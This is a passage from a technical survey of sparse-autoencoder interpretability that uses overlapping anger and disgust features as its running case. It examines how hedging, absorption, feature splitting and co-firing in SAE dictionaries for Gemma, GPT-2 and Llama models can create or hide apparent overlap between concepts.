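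The agreement with sparse probing matters because the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the most accurate. If a model stores related concepts along similar directions, an accurate dictionary would also contain similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200.

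The test is also weak evidence about any one pair. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, so a few emotion features could merge without visibly changing the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. In Gemma-2-2B, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some features cleaner while mixing others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, performed better than BatchTopK at high L0 values.

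### What hedging predicts for anger and disgust

A dictionary of 16,000 features surely has room for anger, and probably for some kinds of disgust. It may lack a separate feature for a narrower concept, such as moral disgust at someone's cruelty. If it does, hedging should put part of that concept into the features for concepts that occur with it, including anger.

The tweets that Schuff and colleagues labelled give a rough idea of how much disgust an anger feature would contain. By majority vote, disgust was present in 24% of the tweets with anger and 3% of those without. If a dictionary trained on such texts had a feature for anger but none for disgust, the explanation based on offsets suggests that the anger feature would contain about 0.21 times as much disgust as anger. Scaled to length 1, its direction would be about (0.98, 0.21).

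Such a feature would look like real evidence of overlap in the emotion study. It would be active on many disgust texts, because these often express anger too, and ablating it would affect both answers. On a purely angry text, where the model's activation is (1, 0), the feature has a strength of 0.98, so ablation subtracts 0.96 from anger and 0.20 from disgust. This lowers the score for "disgust" even though the text contains no disgust. Filtering by entropy score would not remove the feature either, because about 83% of its influence would fall on anger.

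Ablation alone would not identify such a feature, but the signs of the effects are worth checking. Shu and colleagues computed the entropy score from the size of each effect, ignoring its sign. Hedging between positively correlated concepts should produce features that support both "anger" and "disgust". A shared feature that supports one and suppresses the other would need a different explanation.

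### Overlap at two levels of sparsity

Shu and colleagues ran their analysis of the Gemma 3 models twice, on dictionaries with target L0 values of 10 and 100, to see whether sparsity affects the overlap between emotions. Their appendix has heat maps of the overlap for each set of dictionaries, but they do not discuss the difference.

A rough comparison is possible from the number of features selected for each emotion. Adding up the six sets gives the number of memberships, and dividing by the number of different features shows how many emotions the average feature belongs to. (The sums and ratios are not Shu and colleagues' own.)

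| Model | Target L0 | Memberships | Different features | Emotions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 100 | 375 | 313 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 10 | 162 | 134 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 100 | 386 | 322 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 10 | 237 | 186 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 100 | 505 | 437 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 10 | 178 | 170 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 100 | 597 | 518 | 1.15 |
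| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 10 | 163 | 161 | 1.01 |

If a low L0 merged emotions, we would expect them to share more features at an L0 of 10 than at 100. They share slightly more in the 4B models but clearly fewer in the 12B models. In the chat version of Gemma 3 12B at an L0 of 10, features recur only twice across the six emotion sets, so anger and disgust can share at most two.

This is weak evidence against the idea that low L0 produces most of the overlap. The ratio covers all six emotions, and anger and disgust could behave differently from the rest. The entropy score may also have removed some of the worst mixtures. And if the right L0 for these models is anywhere near 200, both sets of dictionaries are too sparse, so the comparison doesn't include a correct dictionary.

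The average effect of ablating a disgust feature was about twice as large at the lower L0 in all four models. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B, for example, it rose from 0.159 to 0.284. The disgust sets also shrank, from 109–126 features to 34–64. How thinly disgust is spread over features therefore depends partly on the SAE. Disgust features were still weaker on average than anger features in every case, so the SAE's sparsity alone does not explain that difference.

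### Repeating the measurement at other widths

In the emotion study, Shu and colleagues report similar trends for dictionary widths of 16,000 and 32,000, but the wider dictionary is for Llama and the narrower ones are for Gemma, so the model changes along with the width. They acknowledge that much wider dictionaries might separate concepts better. For the Gemma 3 dictionaries, the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features.

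The necessary dictionaries already exist. For every layer of the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs with about 256,000 features, at the same two L0 values. For four layers of each model, they released SAEs with up to about a million features, at L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Researchers could use these SAEs to repeat the emotion analysis on the same model, so any difference in overlap would come from the SAE. They would need several L0 values at each width, because the best L0 rises with width. For one combination of width and L0, the release includes SAEs trained from different random starting points, which would show how much the overlap varies by chance.

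The overlap should shrink as the dictionary grows if hedging creates it, but persist if it comes from the model, the concepts or the labels. But features also split as the dictionary grows. A genuine shared feature for offensive conduct might divide into one for insults, which matters mainly for anger, and one for bad table manners, which matters mainly for disgust. The Jaccard index would then fall even though the original feature had not mixed two concepts by mistake. Nested training also complicates the comparison, because the inner dictionaries are narrow, and Chanin and colleagues found that this makes hedging worse.

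A reference that does not depend on the SAE would help to separate these cases. Researchers could train linear probes on the model's activations, using texts labelled for both emotions, to find one direction for anger and one for disgust. They could then measure how much of each direction the shared features contain at every width. Suppose an anger feature in the narrow dictionary contains some of the disgust direction, and its counterpart in the wide dictionary loses this part to a new disgust feature but still fires on the same angry texts. That would be good evidence that the narrow SAE had merged two directions that the model represents separately.

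## First letters and other general concepts: overlap that the dictionary hides

An SAE can also hide what two concepts share. This happens through absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific feature can represent the same information. For example, if anger and disgust both involve strong negative feeling, a dictionary might have a feature for each emotion and still show no overlap between them.

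Absorption is hard to study with emotions because people can disagree about whether a text expresses strong negative feeling. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *A is for Absorption* by studying the first letters of words, which are never in doubt.

### The word that the "starts with S" feature missed

They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter. If the probe classifies a word correctly, the activation must represent its first letter in a way that a single direction can capture. For each letter, they looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe, and usually found one or two clear candidates.

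No dictionary in Gemma Scope matched the probes. At a low L0, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. They missed fewer at a high L0 but fired more often on words that didn't start with their letter.

One dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, has a feature that fires on most words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). It doesn't fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature that responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

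Ablating the "short" feature sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S relative to other letters, while ablating any other feature had little effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, ablating it had little effect too. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of this feature to spell the word. Someone who read only the texts that most strongly activate the main "starts with S" feature would not notice that it misses some words.

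### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect when ablated and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe. The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

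If the probe correctly classifies ten words as starting with S and other features have absorbed three of them, the absorption rate is 30%. The true rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words on which several features share its role.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, so its letter features missed about half of the words because of absorption.

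A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption, because each new specific feature can take over part of a general one.

### Why one feature is cheaper than two

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else the model represents about the word "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is then s + t, because the word always starts with S.

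An accurate dictionary has one feature for s and one for t, and both fire on "short". Two changes let the SAE manage with one:

1. The direction of the "short" feature changes from t to s + t, so this feature can rebuild the whole activation by itself.
2. The encoder direction of the "starts with S" feature changes from s to s − t. On other words with S it still gives s · (s − t) = 1, but on "short" it gives (s + t) · (s − t) = 0.

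Both dictionaries give perfect reconstruction, but the second uses one active feature on "short" instead of two, so no term in the loss is lower for the accurate dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the SAE can get there gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, p₁₁ the frequency of both concepts together, and p₁₀ that of the general concept alone. The average L1 penalty from the two features is

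p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In one experiment with artificial data, a general concept was active on 25% of inputs and a specific concept on 5%, always alongside the general one. Complete absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and each small step towards it lowers the penalty a little. The SAE trained on these data learned the absorbed solution. When the same concepts were independent, it recovered all of them.

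In the proof, the "short" feature's direction can grow longer than 1. If the SAE's directions must have length 1, the feature needs a strength of 1.41 on "short", which still incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two features at strength 1. A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees a place among its active features that it can use to reconstruct something else, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

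Absorption can occur even when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. In another experiment, the specific concept appeared without the general one in 5% of its appearances. The general feature fired at a strength of 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1.00 when the general concept was alone. This is called *partial absorption*.

### How the overlap between anger and disgust could vanish

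Suppose a model has three directions at right angles to each other, n for strong negative feeling, a for what is specific to anger, and d for what is specific to disgust. An angry text has activation n + a, a disgusted text has n + d, and other upsetting texts have n alone. Since both emotions imply strong negative feeling, each can absorb it, just as "short" absorbs "starts with S".

The table compares an accurate dictionary with an absorbed one. The correlation is for four hypothetical texts, one angry, one disgusted and two neutral.

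| | Accurate dictionary | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on angry texts | n and a | n + a |
| Features active on disgusted texts | n and d | n + d |
| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0 |
| Correlation between the two sets | 0.64 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between the specific features | 0 | 0.50 |

The model's activations are the same in both columns. In the accurate dictionary, the two sets share one of three features. After absorption they share none, and the correlation turns negative because the two features never fire on the same text. The cosine rises from 0 to 0.50 because each direction now contains n, which makes up half of its squared length. A researcher who relied only on shared features and correlation would wrongly conclude that the model keeps the emotions entirely separate.

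Shu and colleagues' selection method would miss this overlap, because a feature that fires only on angry texts would not be a candidate for disgust. Ablation could reveal it. If the anger feature supports both answers, ablating it on an angry text should lower the scores for both "anger" and "disgust".

Absorption might explain why emotions shared fewer features at the lower L0 in the Gemma 3 12B dictionaries, even though hedging would predict more sharing. It could also explain why single disgust features had larger effects at that L0, since each would carry more of the signal. However, sharing rose slightly at the lower L0 in the 4B models, and the Gemma 3 dictionaries use a training method meant to prevent absorption. One way to test the explanation would be to check whether the directions of the anger and disgust features contain a common part.

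Texts that express both emotions can have the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when it is cheaper to keep only the general feature and drop the specific ones, which they also call absorption. Suppose that each active feature costs λ and that each emotion's specific part has length α. A text with both emotions costs 2λ with two separate features, or λ + 2α² with a single shared one, because the shared feature leaves out both specific parts. The shared feature is cheaper when λ is greater than 2α². For k emotions at once, the threshold is

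λ = α²k / (k − 1)

When a text expresses only one emotion, the shared feature saves nothing and adds an error of α², so the specific feature is always better. Many mixed texts in a data set could therefore push a dictionary towards visible overlap, while mostly single-emotion texts could push it towards hidden overlap. On artificial data, TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the general feature alongside specific ones.

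### Splitting a concept and combining several

A concept can also split into several narrower features that together cover it fully, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They detected such splits by adding the second feature to a classifier, which clearly improved its F1 score for the letter. Feature splitting does little harm if researchers find all the parts.

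Splitting can change the Jaccard index in either direction, even though the model stays the same. If two sets of 10 features share one, the index is 1/19, or 0.05. If the shared feature splits into three that all matter for both concepts, the index rises to 3/21, or 0.14. If it splits into one feature for each concept, the index falls to 0.

Large dictionaries also combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with two of its six features, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the square with just one. This description is sparser, but a blue square and a blue circle no longer share a feature.

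To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the first. They started with a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small and rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 *meta-features*. The meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The last is another case of a first letter hidden inside a more specific feature.

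The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. By a rough estimate, four well-chosen directions out of 2,304 random ones would explain less than a tenth, so the features share a good deal of structure. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature with the most similar feature from such a dictionary and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Given the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature's own description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

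Small dictionaries also cause problems because they leave concepts out. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and recommend trying several sizes.

An ideal meta-SAE applied to the absorbed dictionary in the table would split the anger feature into n and a, and the disgust feature into n and d. The Jaccard index computed on these components would return to 0.33. Researchers could do the same with real emotion features, although 45% of the variance would remain unexplained. A shared component would not by itself prove absorption, because it would also appear if the model stored the two emotions along similar directions.

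### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption with Matryoshka SAEs. Their largest dictionary had 65,536 features, and four smaller ones made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features also had to reconstruct every activation. The loss adds up all five errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The smallest dictionary probably has no room for a "short" feature. If its "starts with S" feature did not fire on "short", its reconstruction would lack that information, so absorption now has a cost.

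The table compares this method with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same width and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK directions, so the Matryoshka directions shared fewer components, but still many.

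Bussmann and colleagues also reported better results on SCR and TPP, two tests of how well an SAE isolates concepts. These results are now weak evidence, because Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on both tests can get worse the longer an SAE trains. Chanin did not audit the absorption rate. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds dictionaries from multi-dimensional groups and extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts, which are closer to emotions.

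Nesting increases hedging because the smallest dictionaries are narrow. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the specific concepts from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds them. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two errors would partly cancel. In an artificial example with three equally common specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary gave almost perfect features. When the three concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

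On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by a constant factor of about 0.75 at each step inwards gave better results on sparse probing and feature splitting than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption stayed low. A nested dictionary could therefore err either way on anger and disgust. For example, it might preserve a feature for strong negative feeling but mix some anger and disgust into it.

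### Penalising directions that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the meta-SAE during training instead of afterwards. The main SAE and the meta-SAE take turns. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's directions, and the main SAE then pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction dᵢ, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect.

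On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between two features' firing by 7.5%. The average score in a test of a language model's descriptions of the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%, though only 51.6% of the features improved. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. Results on Gemma 2 9B changed in the same direction, but Levinson had not finished training those SAEs and treats the results as preliminary.

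In the examples, the method separates meanings that an ordinary SAE had combined. One feature for "too" became two, for "too hot" and "me too", and on Gemma 2 9B a feature for "cookies" split into baking and web browsing. Recovering a hidden common part is a different task, and Levinson did not measure absorption. In principle the penalty should help, because n + a and n + d are easy to rebuild from a shared n. But a strong penalty can also push directions apart when the model stores them close together. At the highest setting, the correlations rose by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of falling.

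### Comparing directions as well as features

A Jaccard index near zero may therefore mean only that separate features carry what two concepts share, so it is not evidence that the model keeps the concepts apart. Checking requires comparing the features' directions, but the cosine between them may not be enough.

The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If the feature for another word starting with S had the same cosine with the probe, this shared component would add just 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014, to the cosine between the two features. That is less than the typical cosine between two random directions, so the shared component would be too small to distinguish from chance overlap, even though that component determines how the model spells both words.

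Comparing each feature with a probe for the common concept works better. For a probe direction p, the share of the concept that feature i supplies on a given text is

fᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

Chanin and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to ablation for detecting absorption. It takes the feature's strength into account, so it can show a large contribution even when the cosine is small.

For anger and disgust, researchers could train a probe for strong negative feeling on neutral texts and texts about other emotions, such as fear and sadness, then apply it to angry and disgusted texts. If a shared feature supplied most of the probe's signal, the overlap would be visible in the dictionary. If separate anger and disgust features supplied it and no general feature fired, the dictionary would hide the overlap. There would be reason to think that the two emotions do not share this concept only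 if the probe's signal were weak on one of them.

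## Features that fire together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2

Even if a dictionary has separate features for anger and disgust, both may be active on the same text. In the emotion study, the average strengths of the anger and disgust feature sets had a correlation of 0.48, and the features the sets share probably explain less than half of that correlation. Some of the rest may come from different features that fire together. How to interpret this depends on why they fire together.

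Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such features in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024). They used ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, including seven for layer 8 with widths from 768 to 49,152, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

### How often two features should meet by chance

Clarke and colleagues recorded which features were active on each token. For GPT-2, they used samples of about two million tokens and counted a feature as active only if its strength was above 1.5, so that faint activity would not count as firing together.

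If two independent features each fire on 2% of tokens, their chance rate of firing together, p(i)p(j), is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 400 tokens in every million. The table compares such a pair with two others.

| Pair of features | Joint firings per million tokens | Multiple of chance | Jaccard index | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2%, independent | 400 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2% and 2%, with half their tokens in common | 10,000 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
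| 2% and 20%, the rarer one never alone | 20,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Here the Jaccard index compares the sets of tokens on which the two features fire, whereas in the emotion study it compared sets of features.

Clarke and colleagues treated the features as points in a graph and used the Jaccard index as the weight of the link between each pair. Most features had many weak links, so they raised the minimum weight until no connected cluster contained more than 200 features, which left many features with no links.

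They chose the Jaccard index partly to stop very frequent features from linking to everything. The index also weakens the link between a rare feature and a common one that always accompanies it, as the last row shows. A feature for disgust might therefore lose its link to a much more common feature for unpleasant events.

### Fewer clusters in wider dictionaries

Most features were isolated, and a small fraction formed clusters. Many pairs fired together less often than chance would predict, and some fired together more often. In wider dictionaries, the clusters were smaller and fewer pairs exceeded the chance rate. The share of features in a cluster also fell as dictionaries widened, then levelled off.

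Some of this trend is arithmetic. The number of active features per token in GPT-2 levels off at about 30, so doubling the dictionary width roughly halves the average firing rate and cuts the rate at which a typical pair would fire together by chance to a quarter. The limit of 200 features also isn't comparable across widths, since it is 26% of the smallest dictionary and 0.4% of the largest. The fall in the number of pairs that fire together more often than chance is better evidence that features in wide dictionaries fire more independently.

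An isolated feature is not necessarily independent of the others, because the graph keeps only pairs that often fire together. Levinson measured firing in GPT-2 Large with the *phi coefficient*, which is the Pearson correlation between two features when each is recorded only as on or off. The average absolute value of phi over about 209 million pairs was 0.0023. This low average does not show that the features are nearly independent, because it could come largely from pairs that never fire together. With 64 of 20,480 features active per token, the average feature fires on 0.31% of tokens, and two such features that never fire together have a phi of only −0.0031 (this last figure is not Levinson's).

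### From "some of" to "all of"

Many of the clusters that Clarke and colleagues examined fell into two kinds. In *composition*, the meaning depends on the combination of active features. For instance, one cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. It has a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

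The correlation between two such features depends heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose that on five phrases from "some of" to "all of", the first feature has strengths 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0, and the second has 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. They fire together on three of the five phrases, but their correlation is −1, because one falls by the same amount as the other rises. Adding 95 tokens on which neither fires raises the correlation to 0.27. The texts in the emotion study all express some emotion, so a collection with many neutral texts could give quite different correlations for the same features.

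The examples that activate a feature may not show what it does in combination with other features. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven features stand for the days of the week. An eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday, but in combination with the others it marks any day name that has no space before it. A "Friday" without the space activates the Friday feature and the eighth feature about equally. Someone who trusted the labels would think that the dictionary confuses Friday with Tuesday. A feature labelled "anger" that fires on texts expressing disgust could mislead in the same way.

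The SAE itself may also cause composition. A small dictionary has to combine coarse features where a larger one can have a feature for each combination, as with the blue square. In GPT-2, a cluster of five features seems to track a character's position in strings of about ten characters in web addresses. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary might have one feature for each position. For the phrases of quantity, a dictionary of the same width but with an L0 of 22 instead of 80 separated the cases more sharply.

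Related features don't always fire together. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, features for number words such as "two" and "three" form a cluster that does not include the feature for "one", even though the direction of the "one" feature is the closest of all to a probe for number words. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause.

### When the sense of "how" is unclear

The other kind of cluster involves ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one feature fires on "how" in questions such as "How did you guys meet?" and another on "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both fire on ambiguous uses such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B behaves similarly on possessive apostrophes, with different features for named people, people in general and things.

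GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "how" cannot depend on the words that follow. A sentence that is clear as a whole can still be ambiguous at that point. Clarke and colleagues judged the ambiguity by reading examples. A stronger test would check whether the model's predictions for the next words were also divided between the two senses.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to sentences that mislead the reader at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" seems to be what the man hunted until the reader reaches "ran". The study counts a model as considering both readings if features for both are active at the ambiguous noun. More than half of the features for each reading were active. This is better evidence of indecision, because only one reading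 can be right and a later word shows which one.

Ambiguity shows up as two active features only if the dictionary has a separate feature for each sense. Levinson's ordinary SAE had a single feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", so an ambiguous use would have activated the same feature as a clear one.

### A blend of emotions or an undecided model

Anger and disgust can both be present at once, unlike the two senses of "how". Shu and colleagues also read the features at the end of the whole account, so later words cannot explain why both are active.

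The account of the dinner guest and the tablecloth fits composition, because the strengths of the two features could reflect the proportions of anger and disgust, as they do for "many of". Other accounts are ambiguous. Someone who says "He did it again in front of the children" could be furious or revolted, and it would make sense for a model to represent both possibilities.

People see both anger and disgust in some texts. Schuff and colleagues had students label tweets, and 334 of the tweets had a majority for anger and a majority for disgust. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so at least one student marked both emotions on each of these tweets. Troiano and colleagues' readers had to choose a single emotion, so they could not report seeing both.

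Average ratings would not be enough to separate the two explanations. A text that every reader sees as 60% anger and 40% disgust would have the same averages as a text that 60% of readers see as only anger and 40% see as only disgust. Researchers therefore need each reader's ratings for both emotions.

A more direct test is to add evidence for one emotion that is not evidence against the other, such as "The smell made me gag." If the model represents anger and disgust as alternatives, evidence for disgust should make anger less likely. For example, if the two start out equally likely, a sentence that is four times as likely in an account of disgust as in one of anger would reduce the probability of anger from 50% to 20%. If the model represents a blend, the disgust features should become stronger while the anger features stay about the same.

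Researchers could also sample many continuations of the account from the model. If the model represents uncertainty between anger and disgust, some continuations should express anger and others disgust, whereas if it represents a blend, a single continuation should often express both.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Both explanations assume that each feature stands for one emotion. But features can also fire together because they jointly describe a single concept that takes more than one number to specify. For example, a month's position on a circle takes two coordinates. A model might similarly place events by how unpleasant they are and how much someone is to blame.

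*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an ordinary SAE may have to split such a concept across many features. For example, if the concept is a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one feature for each point, it needs 32 directions to reconstruct every point to within 0.1. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its neighbours. If the SAE can use two features at once, four directions are enough.

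More generally, let d be the number of dimensions of the concept, t the length of the activation, ε the permitted error and k the number of features that the SAE can use at once. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error. With one active feature, halving the error doubles this lower bound for a concept with two dimensions and quadruples it for one with three.

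A second proof shows that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE can use enough features at once. For a point of length 1 halfway between two axes, the features for the axes each need a strength of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. A single diagonal feature needs a strength of 1, so its penalty is only 1. The proof does not establish the same preference for TopK SAEs or for the JumpReLU dictionaries in the emotion study.

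The study's own dictionaries consist of groups of directions that switch on together, and sparsity limits the number of active groups. In Mistral-7B, 77 ordinary features met the criterion for responding to the names of months, compared with 8 groups. Each group has eight directions, so the 8 groups contain 64 directions, compared with 77 for the ordinary features.

A test on GPT-2 Small compared groups of directions with features from ordinary dictionaries, allowing both methods the same number of directions. For each of ten families, such as weekdays, colours and animals, a classifier had to predict which member a text mentioned. It was right 86.2% of the time with one group of six directions, and 68.9% of the time with up to six features from the best ordinary dictionary. With 24 directions, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary dictionary therefore contained most of the information,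 but spread over more features. The groups reconstructed the activations slightly less well. None of the ten families consisted of emotions.

Features that describe one concept do not always fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several cases. If a few features supply the concept's coordinates, they are all active whenever the concept is present. If each feature covers its own region, like the 32 directions on the circle, the features do not fire together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture, in which there are more features than necessary and their regions overlap. Clarke and colleagues' graph would miss the features that do not fire together.

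A third feature can also make two others seem connected. Suppose that a feature for strong emotion fires on 20% of texts. Features for anger and disgust fire only on those texts, each on half of them and independently of each other. Each then fires on 10% of all texts, and both fire on 5%, which is five times the 1% expected by chance. Among the emotional texts alone, they fire together only as often as expected by chance.

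To remove such indirect connections, Bhalla and colleagues fit an *Ising model*, a method from physics that estimates the link between two features after accounting for all the others. In this example the link would be zero. In a comparison of nine features for colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three concepts, as did the rate at which one feature fires when another does, but Pearson correlations and cosines did not. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution about the Pearson correlations in the emotion study. Even an Ising model could show a positive link between anger and disgust if the language model represents them as two concepts, because people often feel them together.

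### What happens when one adjective is added

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the active features are a simple list of a text's concepts. If they are, adding a compatible detail, such as describing a shovel as yellow, should add features and remove none. They placed up to five adjectives before a noun and compared the features active on the noun itself.

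On artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved almost as expected. In real language models, adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that were active on the noun alone. More adjectives switched off more features, and the effect was usually larger in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half.

If a noun has 20 active features and "yellow" replaces half of them, the two sets share 10 of 30 features and have a Jaccard index of only 0.33. The feature sets for anger and disgust come from thousands of texts, which should average out much of this variation. The variation is a bigger problem when reading the emotions in a single text from its active features.

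Many of the lost features may have been barely active. Bolik and colleagues counted every feature with a strength above zero, so a faint one counted as much as a dominant one. In their results for the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in an earlier layer had a weighted sum close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Repeating the count with a minimum strength, as Clarke and colleagues did for GPT-2, would show how much of the instability remains when weakly active features are excluded.

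Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference or absorption fully explains the losses. When they added random combinations of feature directions to the activations, some layers lost a similar share of features, but the pattern across layers differed. They also found similar losses in Matryoshka dictionaries, which should have less absorption.

The argument from Matryoshka dictionaries is fairly weak. In the GPT-2 tests of subspace-aware SAEs, absorption kept a letter's main features from firing on 35.0% of words in a Matryoshka dictionary and 21.4% in a BatchTopK one. Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma-2-2B, so absorption could still cause a good part of the losses.

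The active features can change a lot without an equally large change in how the model represents the sentence's meaning. *Priors in Time* (2025) compares 50 confusing sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the SAE's features for different parts of the sentence changed sharply. Another method splits the activation into a predictive part and a part that is new at each token, and the predictive part hardly changed.

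The test for an undecided model therefore needs a control. If adding "The smell made me gag" weakens an anger feature, the cause may be the extra words rather than the evidence for disgust. Researchers could instead add a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "The kitchen light was on", and count only how much more the disgust sentence weakens the feature. They could also track anger with a linear probe, which does not depend on a particular feature crossing its threshold.

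## Sentences with controlled correlations: features that detect one concept but change several

In ordinary text, researchers cannot choose how often two concepts occur together, and readers often disagree about whether a text expresses anger or disgust. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided both problems by generating sentences with concepts they chose. They found that most features responded to a single concept, but steering many features also changed other concepts.

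### Sentences from a grammar

The sentences come from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building a sentence through a series of random choices among the options allowed at each step. Every sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and science, while "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

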